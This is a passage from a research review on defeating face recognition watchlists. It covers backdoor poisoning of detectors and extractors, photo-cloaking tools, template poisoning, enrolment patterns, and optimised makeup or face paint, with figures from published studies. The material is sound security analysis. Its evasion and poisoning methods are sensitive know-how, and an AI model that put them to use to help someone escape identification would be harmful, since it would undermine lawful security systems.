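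Most of the attacks were all-to-one: an insider enrols in the system while wearing the trigger, and anyone else who later wears it matches the insider. This avoids the problem of the missing label, because the attacker does not need the model to recognise any particular person, only to place all faces with the trigger close together.

The researchers trained the detectors either to find a face where there was only a trigger, or to misplace the eyes and other landmarks on a face that carried one. They trained the antispoofing models to accept a spoof with the trigger as a live person. The second column below shows how well each attack worked on the component alone. The third shows the highest survival rate in one complete pipeline, which is the share of pairs of different people that passed every stage and ended in a false match.

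| Component and effect | Success on the component alone | Best survival through a full system |
|---|---|---|
| Detector, misplaced landmarks | up to 99.6% | 93.4% |
| Detector, invented faces | up to 99.3% | 71.8% |
| Antispoofing model, spoofs accepted as live | 99.9% to 100% | 82.5% |
| Extractor, all-to-one match | up to 100% | 71.3% |

Some attacks failed. One detector never learned the misplaced landmarks (the attack's success rate was 0.6%), and one trigger that had fooled the antispoofing models on their own had a survival rate of only 0.2% in the full system. The researchers think alignment spoiled the trigger's pattern. Clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned images keep their true labels, depended heavily on the trigger. With a small patch, one extractor matched 97.8% of the pairs that reached it when the poisoned images had false labels, but only 4.1% when they had true ones.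 With a larger trigger resembling a mask, the two rates were almost equal.

A more ambitious attack used a "master face", which matches many enrolled people at once and would remove the need for an insider. It failed on every extractor. The best success rate was 15.2%, and the highest rates came from models that had trained badly.

With one extractor, the all-to-one attack still succeeded at least 99.5% of the time when one training image in 2,000 was poisoned, but only 0.4% to 4.2% of the time when one in 10,000 was. The researchers trained in batches of about a thousand images, so at the lower rate most batches contained no poison. They suggest that the model lost what it had learned about the trigger between poisoned batches. Chen's team had needed to poison only one image in 12,000 for their closed-set models. The set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but a few dozen images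 might not be enough to poison a modern extractor trained on millions.

The figures so far come from triggers added to image files. The team also ran a small test with real objects. They printed a trigger for the invented-face attack, and the attack survived the full system more than 95% of the time. The misplaced-landmark attack was less reliable, because the detector flickered between the right positions and the wrong ones. They tested the extractor attack by using a sticky note as the trigger and photographing ten people over two days. About 70% of pairs from the same day matched falsely. The rate fell to about 20% when the two photographs came from different days, as a reference photograph and a street image nearly always do. The lighting is a likely reason for the drop.

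### How a fault in the detector reaches the match

A poisoned detector could do more damage than a poisoned extractor, even though a detector doesn't distinguish one person from another, because each stage uses the output of the one before.

The poisoned detector finds a face with the trigger and puts the box around it correctly, but it reports the landmarks as if the face were tilted by 30 degrees. The alignment stage rotates and crops the image to correct a tilt that isn't there, which leaves a crooked face. Neither of the later models has seen faces like this in training. In the worst case, the antispoofing model accepted 97.6% of them as live, and the extractor matched 98.3% of the pairs of different people that reached it, although both models were clean. The detector itself had found 97.4% of the faces. The product of the three rates is the survival rate:

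0.974 × 0.976 × 0.983 = 0.934

Part of that 93.4% is probably due to the trigger, a wave pattern over the whole face, rather than the crooked crop. In another test, where the detector and the extractor were both clean, the extractor still matched 89.6% of pairs of different people who carried a pattern of this type, because two faces covered with the same stripes look more alike.

The results for a small patch are better evidence that the fault spreads. With a clean detector, a clean extractor matched only 2.9% of pairs with a patch on each face. When the detector misplaced the landmarks, the extractor matched about 83%. (The comparison is rough because the patches were not identical and the first test used spoof images.) However, the attack survived the full system only 29% of the time, because the antispoofing model rejected about two thirds of the crooked faces.

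### Does a false match imply a miss?

Le Roux and colleagues say that their study does not cover evasion. Most of the other work also focuses on gaining access, rather than on letting a wanted person pass a watchlist camera without a match. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) warns of insiders who poison a dataset so that the model takes them for someone with more privileges, and *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) is about getting a particular spoof accepted as a live face.

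In an open-set system, a person can match somebody else and still match themselves. Suppose that the woman from the earlier example wears an all-to-one trigger. Her ordinary probe scores 0.62 against her watchlist photograph, and the threshold is 0.40. In a simple model, the trigger mixes a fixed direction, the same for everyone who wears it, into her embedding. If *t* is the similarity between two unrelated people who both wear the trigger, and the fixed direction is at right angles to their ordinary faces, then:

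her score against her own photograph = 0.62 × √(1 − *t*)

With *t* = 0.50, two strangers wearing the trigger match each other, so the attack counts as a success. Her score falls to 0.44, which is still high enough for the system to recognise her. It misses her only if *t* is above about 0.58. When *t* is between 0.40 and 0.58, every impersonation succeeds but every evasion fails. We can't tell from a published success rate of 98% or 100% whether a poisoned model's *t* is high enough for evasion, because the rate counts only the pairs that passed the threshold, not their scores.

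There is some reason to expect that a trigger could also make a model miss the person wearing it. One of the master face attacks put the trigger on random people's photographs and shuffled their names. In those images the face doesn't help predict the name, so a model trained on them learns that a face with the trigger could belong to anyone. The poisoned extractors placed these faces so close together that, on their own, they matched between 95.5% and 100% of pairs of different people when both wore the trigger. It would be surprising if they still recognized the wearer as well as they would without the trigger. The measurement that would test this is missing, but it would be easy to make by comparing a face with the trigger to an ordinary photograph of the same person.

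The misplaced landmarks may also cause a miss. A crooked crop that resembles other people's crooked crops presumably looks much less like its owner's passport-style portrait. The published test again compared only different people, so it did not measure misses.

Antispoofing can help an evader. When the extractor was poisoned, a clean antispoofing model let through only about a fifth of the faces with a small patch, so most impersonation attempts failed. Such a rejection would help someone trying to avoid recognition, unless the system reported it to a guard. But the published figures do not establish that the patch caused the rejections. An attacker could also poison the antispoofing model so that it treats a live wearer as a spoof. This would swap the same two labels in the opposite direction and should be about as easy to teach, though none of these studies tried it.

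### Detectors that overlook a person

The best direct evidence for evasion by poisoning comes from models that detect people rather than faces. In *Dangerous Cloak*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) trained such detectors to ignore anyone wearing a particular T-shirt, bought online for about $3.50. They filmed volunteers in that shirt and in others, then drew a box around everyone in each frame except the person wearing the trigger shirt. In face recognition, a poisoned label gives a false name instead of omitting the person.

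The researchers tested the detectors on 19 videos with about 11,800 frames, shot indoors and outdoors at varying distances, angles and light levels. Against three detectors that find objects in a single pass, the attack's average success rate was above 98% in nearly all of the six general settings. In a separate indoor comparison, it was 90.5% against one of them and 94.7% against another. The poisoned detectors were as good as clean detectors at finding other people. Distance and poor light weakened the attack most because they gave the camera a worse view of the shirt.

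Poisoned data alone did not work on a two-stage detector, which first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them. Ma and colleagues also had to alter the training process, which gave success rates of up to 94%. They also tried an attack in which a developer fine-tunes a pretrained model that already has the backdoor. Success against one detector fell to 78%, which is still high. *TransCAB* (2022) adds a clean-annotation version, in which a person checking the training images would find no missing boxes.

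No one seems to have published the same experiment on a face detector. There is reason to think it would work, because the face detectors in Le Roux's pipelines learned to invent faces and misplace landmarks with almost perfect reliability, and they are single-pass detectors, the type that Ma's team could poison with data alone. But making an object disappear is harder than mislabeling it, because a detector proposes many overlapping boxes for each object and the backdoor has to suppress all of them. A face detector also relies on the face much more than a street-scene detector relies on a shirt, so a trigger that leaves the face uncovered may have less influence.

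### Hiding someone who wears no trigger

A trigger is inconvenient for a fugitive, who must wear it visibly at every camera. Could poisoned data instead make a model miss someone without a trigger, as weight surgery does?

Removing a person's photographs from the training set would not make an open-set model miss them, because such a model recognises people who were not in its training data. Mislabelling the photographs seems more promising, and a privacy experiment has tested a very similar approach. In *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion*, Zakharov (2025) tried to make a modern extractor forget ten randomly chosen people, and repeated the test with three different groups of ten. One method was to continue training the extractor on their photographs with random names attached.

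When the model was tested as a closed-set classifier, its accuracy on new photographs of the ten people fell from 98.2% to zero. But when it was used to search a gallery, the right person still came first 98.17% of the time, the same as before. The average similarity between two photographs of the same person also stayed at 0.615. The false names had changed the label the model attached to each group of embeddings, but had not broken up the groups. This is the clearest sign that results from closed-set poisoning cannot be carried over to a watchlist. However, Zakharov chose settings that kept the model accurate for everyone else, so the experiment is not quite a test of an attack, and a careless attacker might do more damage.

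Another method had a larger effect by giving each photograph the name of a wrong person whom the model easily confused with the right one. The average similarity fell to 0.255, so a live system using the 0.40 threshold from the earlier example could well miss many of these matches. In the ranked search, though, the right person still came first 96.5% of the time. Choosing these labels also requires access to the model, so a contributor of images without that access could not simply copy the method.

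Zakharov had more success with a loss that pushes photographs of the same person apart. The average similarity dropped to 0.086, and the right person came first in 66% of searches, or 56% with 75,000 other images added to the gallery. In a different collection with more photographs of each person, the figure was 52%. The model recognized other people almost as well as before in the first two tests, but in the third, the rate of correct first results for them fell from 74.1% to 69.7%.

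Those ten people had about 15 photographs each in the gallery, some near-duplicates, so a search had many chances to find a close one. A wanted person with a single custody photograph would probably be the top match less often. But this method, like Voth's, requires control of the training. Someone with that control could hide a chosen face without a trigger and would have little need to poison the data.

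## Can altered reference photographs prevent a later match?

Altered reference photographs can prevent a later match if the person controls every photograph the system holds of them and the operator keeps the same software. Two tools, Fawkes (2020) and LowKey (2021), let people alter their pictures slightly before posting them online. In their developers' tests, commercial face recognition services that had enrolled the altered pictures usually failed to recognise the same people in unaltered photographs. Newer models soon overcame much of this protection. It also has little bearing on police and border galleries, because the authority takes or checks the photographs.

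### How an altered photograph causes a miss

An altered reference photograph has an embedding in the wrong place, while the probe is an ordinary photograph. The model that produces the embeddings is unchanged, unlike with weight surgery or poisoned training data. The person needs no access to the system and wears nothing unusual at the camera, but has to act before the operator collects the reference photograph.

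Suppose that the woman from the earlier example altered her photograph before it reached the gallery, and that this turned its embedding through an angle *φ*, in a direction that has nothing to do with her face. Then:

her score against the altered photograph = 0.62 × cos *φ*

With a threshold of 0.40, the system misses her once *φ* exceeds about 50 degrees. At 80 degrees her score is 0.11. A human viewer still recognises her in the photograph because the tool changes each pixel only slightly. It changes many pixels, and chooses the changes by optimisation so that their effects on the embedding add up.

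Some operators train a classifier on each person's photographs instead of comparing embeddings. A classifier trained on altered photographs links the person's name to features their real face lacks, so it later labels the real face with somebody else's name.

### What Fawkes achieved

*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) addresses the classifier case. Its tool finds a person whose embeddings are very unlike the user's and alters each of the user's photographs to move its embedding towards that person's.

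The researchers tested the tool on two collections of celebrity photographs, altering one person's pictures and training a classifier on the whole collection. When the tool and the classifier used the same extractor, the classifier misidentified every unaltered test photograph of that person. The effect weakened when the extractors differed. The researchers then retrained the tool's extractor to be less sensitive to small changes, so that its alterations would also work on other models. With these new alterations, the classifier misidentified between 95% and 100% of the unaltered test photographs.

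The commercial test was much smaller. It used 82 photographs of one of the researchers, 50 for enrolment and 32 as probes. Ordinary alterations protected the researcher 100% of the time against Microsoft's Azure Face, 34% of the time against Amazon's Rekognition, and never against Face++, a Chinese service. Robust alterations worked 100% of the time against all three.

Rekognition is the closest of these to a watchlist because it compares the probe with stored images and does not train on them, as Shan and colleagues explain. They had not designed Fawkes for that kind of system. A result from 32 pictures of one face is also weak evidence of how well a tool would work for the public.

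### LowKey, and a larger test

*LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) directly targets the gallery of reference photographs. Its tool pushes a photograph's embedding away from its original position in four models at once, in the hope that the change will also work on models only the vendor has seen. It repeats the calculation on a blurred copy so that an operator cannot undo the alteration just by smoothing the image.

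The Rekognition test used photographs of 530 known people and a million pictures of others. The reference images of 100 people, chosen at random, were altered. The Azure test used only the photographs of the 530 known people. Fawkes was run at its highest setting for comparison. The table shows how often each service still found the right person.

| Reference images | Rekognition, ranked first | Rekognition, in the top 50 | Azure, ranked first |
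|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Altered with Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| Altered with LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

The Fawkes row is hard to reconcile with 100% protection. The tests differed in the number of faces and perhaps in how they counted success. Shan's team checked whether the service identified their colleague, which on Rekognition requires a score above a threshold. Cherepanova's team checked how high the right person ranked. As with weight surgery, that rank can stay high even when the score falls below the threshold. Fawkes made almost no difference for an investigator who looks through 50 candidates.

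LowKey did less well on full-size photographs. In a test with ten people, Rekognition's top 50 included the right person for 32.5% of probes with the strongest alteration and 94.5% with the weakest, compared with 98.5% for unaltered pictures. Stronger alterations are also easier to see. Cherepanova and colleagues describe changed skin texture and added spots, and suggest that it may be impossible to fool the best systems without visible changes.

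### Why the protection runs out

Shan and colleagues admitted that Fawkes was not future-proof, but they expected tools like it to improve as recognisers did. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue that such tools can't keep pace in this way, because once an operator has copied a photograph, its owner can't alter that copy. The operator can switch to a new recogniser at any time and run it on the old photographs, so an alteration has to defeat every recogniser the operator will ever use.

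If each new model had a one in five chance of recognizing a face despite a given alteration, the alteration would have about a 33% chance of working against all of the next five models. A better tool released later protects only the photographs that its users post after its release.

(The title speaks of data poisoning, but in the main experiments nobody trained the extractor on the users' photographs. The altered pictures served as reference images, and the system returned the name attached to the nearest one.)

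The researchers used over 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. For each of 20 people in turn, they altered all of the person's stored pictures and searched with unaltered ones. With an older extractor, the system misidentified protected users 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for everyone else. When the operator trained a simple classifier on top of a fixed extractor, the error rate for the updated Fawkes and LowKey was at least 93%, another sign that tests on classifiers overstate how well the tools work.

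An operator who knows about the tools can respond at once. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran public photographs through Fawkes and LowKey, then trained the extractor to give the altered and unaltered versions of a face similar embeddings. It then misidentified users of the tools no more often than it misidentified the average person. They also trained a detector that caught 99.8% of altered photographs, and 99.8% of the photographs it flagged had been altered. An operator could use it to discard altered photographs or to look into the people who posted them. A detector trained on one tool's photographs didn't always work on another's. One trained on LowKey photographs caught only 43.9% of those altered with Fawkes.

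An operator who has never heard of these tools can defeat them by waiting for newer extractors. The original Fawkes, released in July 2020, had a substantial effect on only one of the extractors tested, the one it was built to fool. A major update in April 2021 caused a 100% error rate on its new target and also worked on several older extractors, but it failed against MagFace, a model published a month before the update. The update also didn't protect people who had already used the original version. When half of a person's pictures carried the old alteration and half the new one, the error rate on the update's target model was just 6%.

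LowKey lasted better. It still worked against MagFace and largely failed only against a version of CLIP, OpenAI's general-purpose image model, that the researchers had adapted to faces. Even the adapted model misidentified LowKey users 16% of the time, about twice its ordinary error rate, and it was somewhat less accurate than the best face models on unaltered pictures. The researchers therefore ran MagFace first and used the adapted model only when MagFace found no confident match. The combination was at least as accurate as MagFace alone and kept most of the adapted model's resistance to altered pictures.

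The effect of time was also tested on ordinary object recognition, where many models with known release dates are available. Images were altered to defeat four models from around 2015, and those models' accuracy fell from 93% to zero, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the top five guesses. Another model, from December 2015, scored 36% on the same images. One from October 2020 scored 86%, compared with 97% on unaltered images.

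The face recognisers in these experiments are at least five years old, so the percentages don't show how a new tool would fare against a current product. The argument about timing doesn't depend on those percentages. It allows for short-term protection, because a person who needs to go unrecognised for a week only has to defeat the software in use that week. But they would have to know which software that was, and they couldn't easily check whether the alteration had worked.

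### One unaltered photograph is enough

Suppose the gallery holds ten photographs of the woman. Nine are altered and score 0.11 against her probe, and one is unaltered and scores 0.62. The search uses the best score, so the system recognises her. The altered photographs can't lower that score unless the system averages a person's images into a single template.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that one unaltered picture among a person's stored photographs was enough to defeat the tools they tested. The tools work a little better against classifiers, because classifiers learn from the whole set of photographs. Even so, Fawkes's protection rate dropped below 39% when more than 15% of a person's training photographs were unaltered.

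Few people could meet this condition. Friends, employers and newspapers post pictures of them too, and most adults had photographs online before either tool existed. An operator can restrict the gallery to pictures from before 2020.

Shan and colleagues propose a partial remedy: the user opens a second account under another name and fills it with pictures whose embeddings are close to those of the user's real face. With this second account, a classifier failed to identify the user at least 87% of the time when fewer than 31% of the training photographs were unaltered. In a gallery search, the decoys would add a strong wrong candidate without removing the right one, so an investigator reading down the list could still find the user.

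Even when every photograph is altered, having more of them helps the operator. The ten people in LowKey's full-size test had about 17 reference images each, and Rekognition ranked the right person in its top 50 for 32.5% of probes. With five reference images each, it did so for 11%. If each altered image had an independent chance *p* of producing such a match, then 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁷ = 0.325, which makes *p* about 2.3%, and five images would give 10.9%. The close agreement is partly luck, since the images can't be fully independent, but it suggests that an altered photograph protects best when it is the only one of that person in the gallery.

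### Who controls the photographs in a security gallery

Police take custody photographs themselves, so the subject never handles the file. Police often have only one or a few photographs of a wanted person, which would suit this attack if the person had supplied them. Shan and colleagues expect Fawkes to have less effect on law enforcement and other agencies with legal access to face images than on companies that build unauthorised models from public pictures.

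Passport and visa photographs are less clear-cut, because an applicant may be able to supply the picture, and an official who checks it for likeness and quality might accept a subtle alteration. But subtler alterations protect less. When Cherepanova and colleagues made LowKey's changes a little smaller, Rekognition had the right person in its top 50 for 17.2% of probes, up from 2.4%. An altered passport photograph would also have to defeat every recogniser the authority used until the passport expired, and it would cause its owner trouble at automated passport gates.

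The protection is more relevant when police search a gallery that a company has gathered from the web. Clearview AI, for example, had collected more than 3 billion online photographs by the time Fawkes appeared. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that criminals could use their tool to hide from agencies that rely on such a company. This could help somebody who has no custody record and has altered every picture of themselves online, but a single unaltered photograph tagged with their name would probably defeat the protection.

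### Templates that update themselves

Attackers can also corrupt a person's stored reference data, called a template, after enrolment. Some systems, including the face unlock on Apple's phones, add new images to the template to keep up with ageing, beards and glasses. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) studies an attacker who exploits these updates to gain access to somebody else's device.

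The attacker has one photograph of the owner and can stand in front of the sensor. He wears coloured glasses with a pattern that makes the system accept him as the owner. The system adds his image to the template, which now extends slightly towards his real face. He returns with different glasses that disguise him less, and repeats this until the system accepts him without glasses.

The number of visits depends on how the system uses the template. In a simplified example, embeddings are points on a line, with the owner's ten stored images at 0 and the attacker's face at 10. The system accepts any face within a distance of 6. If it compares a new face with the nearest stored image, one accepted image at 6 is enough, because the attacker's face is then 4 away from a stored image. If it compares a new face with the average of all stored images, the attacker needs ten accepted images, because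 each one moves the average only a little.

Lovisotto and colleagues simulated the attack on dataset photographs, adding the glasses digitally, for 1,000 pairs of attacker and victim and three recognition models. They counted an attack as successful if the system accepted more than half of the attacker's ordinary photographs. With the nearest-image rule, the attack succeeded for 38% to 61% of the pairs after one added image and for at least 93% after three. With the average, it succeeded for 9% to 20% after three images and for 77% to 97% after ten. These figures assume that the attacker knows the model. When he had to work from a different one, he succeeded about 15% of the time.

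The attacker wants to be recognised as the phone's owner, not to evade recognition. He also wants the system to keep recognising the owner, because an owner who is locked out will enrol again and undo the attack. The owner's original images stay in the template, so the miss rate barely changed.

A system that discards old images can be made to reject the genuine user. Lovisotto and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a system that stored five images and dropped the oldest. It rejected the genuine user more than 40% of the time after five injected images and more than 90% after ten. A self-updating watchlist with the same rule might miss a wanted person in this way. But the system adds an image only after it finds a match, so a wanted person who tried this would set off an alert on every visit.

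Lovisotto and colleagues also found a way to detect the attack. The injected images all shift the template towards the attacker, whereas genuine changes in appearance shift it in more varied directions. A check for this pattern caught more than 99% of attacks by the second image. When the check was set to miss attacks at the same rate as it wrongly flagged genuine updates, that rate was between 5% and 8%, and up to 15% when the owner had started wearing glasses.

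### An insider who enrols with a pattern

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, corrupted the reference image during enrolment. (Chen and colleagues (2017), who poisoned training data, are a different team.) In their FIBA attack, an employee or student enrols while wearing a printed pattern on part of the face. This has the same effect as the all-to-one attacks on training data, but the attacker never tampers with the model or its training data.

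A printed pattern can make two people match because extractors rely heavily on a small part of the face. The pattern covers that part in both the reference image and the probe, so the two images share the features that most affect the score. Chen and colleagues tested five commercial services with 25 pairs of volunteers, matching each of five insiders with each of five intruders, all wearing printed patterns. When the insiders also enrolled in front of a camera, two services each accepted 24 of the 25 pairs, and the others accepted 14, 8 and 2.

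Three commercial devices with liveness checks also gave uneven results. One accepted all 25 pairs and another accepted 5. The paper gives the third device's result as both 42% and 13 out of 25, which would be 52%. All three devices accepted every pair when the intruder also wore a face mask, because the mask hid most of what remained of the intruder's face. The researchers recommend that systems ask people to remove their masks, and that operators look for patches when they enrol someone.

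FIBA is a form of impersonation, and Chen and colleagues measured only whether one patterned face matched another. Evasion would depend on whether the insider's bare face still matched the patterned reference image. It might well not, since in a preliminary experiment a patch covering a tenth of the image greatly reduced a person's similarity to their own unaltered photograph. In that case, a wanted person could wear the pattern once, at enrolment, and later walk past the camera undisguised. But FIBA depends on people enrolling themselves through an app or an unattended device, and an officer taking a custody photograph would tell the person to take the pattern off.

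## Can a person's altered appearance defeat an unaltered system?

A person can make an unaltered system miss them by changing how they look, and covering the face is still the simplest way. Researchers have also used optimisation to design changes that leave the face visible. In a 2021 test with live cameras, optimised makeup cut the share of frames in which the system recognised the wearer from 48% to about 1%. In a 2026 test with face paint, several newer models still recognised people more than 90% of the time.

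The attacker needs no access to the system, but usually can't find out how it responded.

### Ordinary disguise and optimised change

A scarf, a low hat or a pair of dark glasses removes information about the face. The detector may not find the face at all, and if it does, the extractor has to use the part still visible. The wearer can't control where the embedding ends up. An adversarial change instead adds misleading information, which the attacker computes to move the embedding away from that of the person's reference image.

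The direction of the move matters a great deal. The woman in the earlier example has a probe 52 degrees from her reference image, and the system misses her beyond about 66 degrees. If a change turns her embedding directly away from the reference, 15 degrees is enough. If it turns the embedding in an unrelated direction, her score is 0.62 × cos *φ*, as it was for an altered reference photograph, and the turn has to be about 50 degrees. Nearly every random direction is unrelated in this sense. A small optimised change can therefore do what an ordinary one does only if it is much larger. (No real change to a face can push the embedding in exactly the ideal direction, so the true advantage is smaller than these angles suggest.)

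People have long tried to design such disguises by hand. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, a survey by Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023), describes patterned scarves, masks and special makeup, and concludes that these usually work only against simple software. A full mask is an exception, since it hides nearly everything the extractor uses.

*Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026), which presents optimised face paint, concedes that covering the face would usually give simpler and stronger anonymity. But a covered face attracts people's attention, and an officer can ask someone to uncover it. The researchers who began this line of work wanted a change that bystanders would not notice and that the wearer could plausibly deny if the system failed.

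An experiment on optimised changes therefore needs to compare them with both the bare face and an ordinary change of about the same size. Without the second comparison, the experiment can't rule out that some of the effect comes merely from putting something on the face.

### What the attacker optimises

The attacker looks for a change, limited to part of the face, that makes the face as unlike its reference image as possible under the conditions the camera is likely to meet. In symbols, the attacker chooses *d* to minimise:

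average over *t* of similarity( *f*(*t*(*x* + *d*)), *r* )

Here *x* is the person's face, *d* is the change, *t* is one combination of pose, distance and lighting, *f* is the extractor, and *r* is the embedding of the reference image. Similarity means cosine similarity. The computer simulates the change on photographs, calculates which small adjustments would lower the average score, makes them, and repeats.

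Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, call this averaging "expectation over transformation". Suppose one change gives the woman scores of 0.05 facing the camera, 0.55 with her head turned and 0.60 in dim light, for an average of 0.40. Another change gives 0.30, 0.32 and 0.34, for an average of 0.32. The first change gives a much lower score on a frontal photograph, but only the second keeps her below the threshold of 0.40 in all three conditions.

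A low average score doesn't guarantee evasion, though. Scores of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.60 average only 0.27, yet the system recognises the person every time the third condition occurs. Someone walking past a video camera passes through many conditions, and one good frame may be enough for the system to recognise them.

The attacker also rarely has *r*, because the operator holds the gallery. The attacker can instead use another photograph of the same person, because its embedding should be close to *r*. For example, *From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026) minimises the similarity between a person's face with the change and the same face without it.

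### Transfer to a model the attacker lacks

To adjust a change efficiently, the attacker needs to calculate how each part of the image affects the score. This requires access to the model's internals, which someone facing a police camera doesn't have. In some black-box attacks, the attacker sends a system many images and learns from the results. A person walking past a watchlist camera doesn't see its results, although an arrest might reveal a match.

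The usual solution, called transfer, is to compute the change on a model the attacker does have, known as a surrogate, and hope that it also fools the target. Fawkes and LowKey used this approach for photographs. Transfer can work because face recognition models learn the same task, often from similar pictures, and tend to rely on similar features. Attackers often use several surrogates so that the change doesn't depend on a quirk of just one.

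Borsukiewicz and colleagues measured transfer by adding patterns digitally to a standard set of face photographs. One target was TransFace, a recent model that uses a transformer, a newer kind of network than FaceNet's. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 99.8%. A pattern computed on TransFace itself cut this to 46.6%, but one computed on FaceNet cut it to 36.4%. This shows that a change can transfer between two quite different designs. It doesn't show that attackers do better without the target model. Both searches covered the same range of possible patterns, so the search on TransFace could in principle have found the FaceNet pattern too, and must have stopped at a poorer solution.

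Transferred attacks are still less reliable than attacks made with direct access to the target, and some kinds of partial knowledge help more than others. *FACESEC* (2021), a study of five face recognition systems, found that knowing the target's network design matters much more in black-box attacks than knowing its training data. A vendor that keeps its design secret may therefore make attacks harder, although many products probably build on published designs.

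### From an image file to a camera

Evading recognition is much easier for an attacker who can edit the image file. The system reads exactly the pixel values the attacker chose, so the attacker can spread the change over the whole face and keep it invisible. But this requires access to the path between the camera and the recogniser, or a system that accepts pictures from its users, and a person on the street has neither.

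In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) measured how much a camera interferes with an alteration to a face. When they could alter any pixel of the face, they evaded recognition in every attempt, with an average change of only 1.7 per pixel on a scale that runs to 255. Printing and scanning an alteration introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, about 13 times as large as that change.

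A change that a camera must capture therefore has to be coarser and easier to see, and attackers usually confine it to something the person can wear or carry. Even so, it can lose much of its effect before it reaches the recogniser, because light and head angle vary, the lens and sensor add noise, and the camera's software adjusts colours and compresses the picture. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a survey of 112 methods for hiding identity, reports that changes designed without a model of this process are substantially less successful after realistic capture. Nguyen and colleagues add that a surveillance system may have several cameras with different settings, and may also recognise people by the way they walk, which altering the face does not hide.

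Success on image files is therefore weak evidence about people. When a study reports results for both, the result for people is more relevant to a watchlist.

### Eyeglass frames in 2016

Sharif and colleagues made the first well-known attempt to design an optimised change that would still work when captured by a camera. They computed colour patterns for eyeglass frames, which covered about 6% of the face image, and wore the frames themselves. The attack was white-box and targeted two closed-set classifiers, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. Both classifiers had been trained to recognise the three researchers who took part.

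The three researchers photographed themselves indoors, at a fixed distance, with neutral expressions and small changes of pose, taking 30 to 50 pictures of each person per session. Without the frames, both classifiers identified every picture correctly. With them, the 143-person classifier misidentified every picture, and the 10-person classifier misidentified all the pictures of one researcher, 97% of the second's and 80% of the third's.

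At first, the 10-person classifier still recognised the third researcher in every picture when he wore frames of the standard size. He was the only person in its training set who wore glasses, and the researchers suspect that it had learned to associate glasses with him. His success rate reached 80% only with larger frames that covered 10% of the image.

These results established that an optimised change can survive printing and photography, but they provide little evidence about watchlists. An attack on a closed-set classifier succeeds as soon as any other name becomes more likely than the right one. Sharif's team had built both classifiers by training a new final layer on an existing extractor, and they did not measure how far the embeddings moved. An open-set system that compared those embeddings with the embedding of a stored photograph might still have found a match. The team also attacked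 a commercial system without knowing its internals, but the aim was impersonation.

In *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2018), the same team trained a neural network on pictures of real glasses so that the patterns it produced would look less strange.

### Makeup and a simulated blacklist

In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021), Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a police watchlist. They enrolled ten men and ten women aged 20 to 28 on a simulated blacklist, with two frontal photographs of each. The gallery also held everyone in the LFW dataset. Two cameras with different angles and lighting filmed a corridor.

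The attacker in this study had no access to the target, a version of ArcFace, and used FaceNet as a surrogate. The researchers took a third photograph of each participant and digitally added ordinary makeup, in everyday colours, to the parts of the face that most influenced FaceNet. They repeated this until FaceNet no longer recognised the person, and a makeup artist then copied the result onto the participant's face. They optimised the placement and amount of makeup rather than a pattern of pixels, which probably helped the attack still work on camera.

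Each participant walked down the corridor three times, once with a bare face, once with the optimised makeup, and once with random makeup that was roughly as strong or stronger. The table gives the share of frames in which the system recognised the person, out of those in which it detected a face.

| | Bare face | Random makeup | Optimised makeup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 42.61% | 31.69% | 0.90% |
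| Men | 52.53% | 35.78% | 1.53% |
| All | 47.57% | 33.73% | 1.22% |

This study is especially useful because it also tested random makeup, which lowered the rate by about 14 percentage points, compared with 46 for the optimised makeup. Something like 30% of the effect might therefore have come from wearing any makeup, and the rest from choosing it to mislead the model. The optimised makeup wasn't heavier than the random makeup. In the digital versions, its colour intensity averaged 2.64 on the researchers' measure, compared with 2.85 for the random makeup.

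In still images, both models recognised every participant with random digital makeup and nobody with the optimised kind. Random makeup had an effect only in the corridor, where the system was already failing in more than half the frames. If a person's score is just above the threshold, a small drop is enough for the system to miss them.

The system recognised bare faces in only 47.57% of frames, but it identified all 20 participants when they walked by without makeup because it needed only seven recognised frames to raise an alert. The percentage of frames recognised is a more sensitive measure of the attack than of the system's usefulness. How often an evader would get through depends on how many frames the cameras collect.

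Individual results with random makeup varied widely. One woman's rate fell from 34.74% to 4.39%, too low for either camera to raise an alert, while another's rose from 49.52% to 54.46%. Each person walked only once in each condition, so some of this variation must be chance. The drop with optimised makeup is much too large and consistent to be chance, but a difference of a third of a percentage point either way from the 1.22% is not meaningful.

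The more serious limits concern how widely the result applies. The experiment used one target model, one corridor and one group of young adults. The makeup artist worked from a design made for each participant, and nobody tested whether the makeup still worked after a few hours of wear or on another day. ArcFace was a leading model at the time, but face recognition has improved since.

### Face paint against ten models

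Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested some of those later models. They aimed to protect the privacy of people at protests or parades, and the Luxembourg Army paid for the research. They wanted a painted pattern that would work on any face, so that users would not have to compute their own. Such a pattern is harder to design than makeup for one person.

The researchers photographed 20 people with a bare face, a random pattern and each of two optimised patterns, in five poses and at two distances. This gave 1,120 photographs, including some with glasses. They then used ten openly available models to compare photographs of the same person, with thresholds set for the bare-faced pictures taken that day. The table gives the accuracy of each model, with results for the more effective optimised pattern in the last column.

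| Model | Bare face | Random pattern | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% |
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 98.6% | 90.0% | 55.3% |
| SFace (synthetic training faces) | 98.9% | 90.2% | 68.0% |
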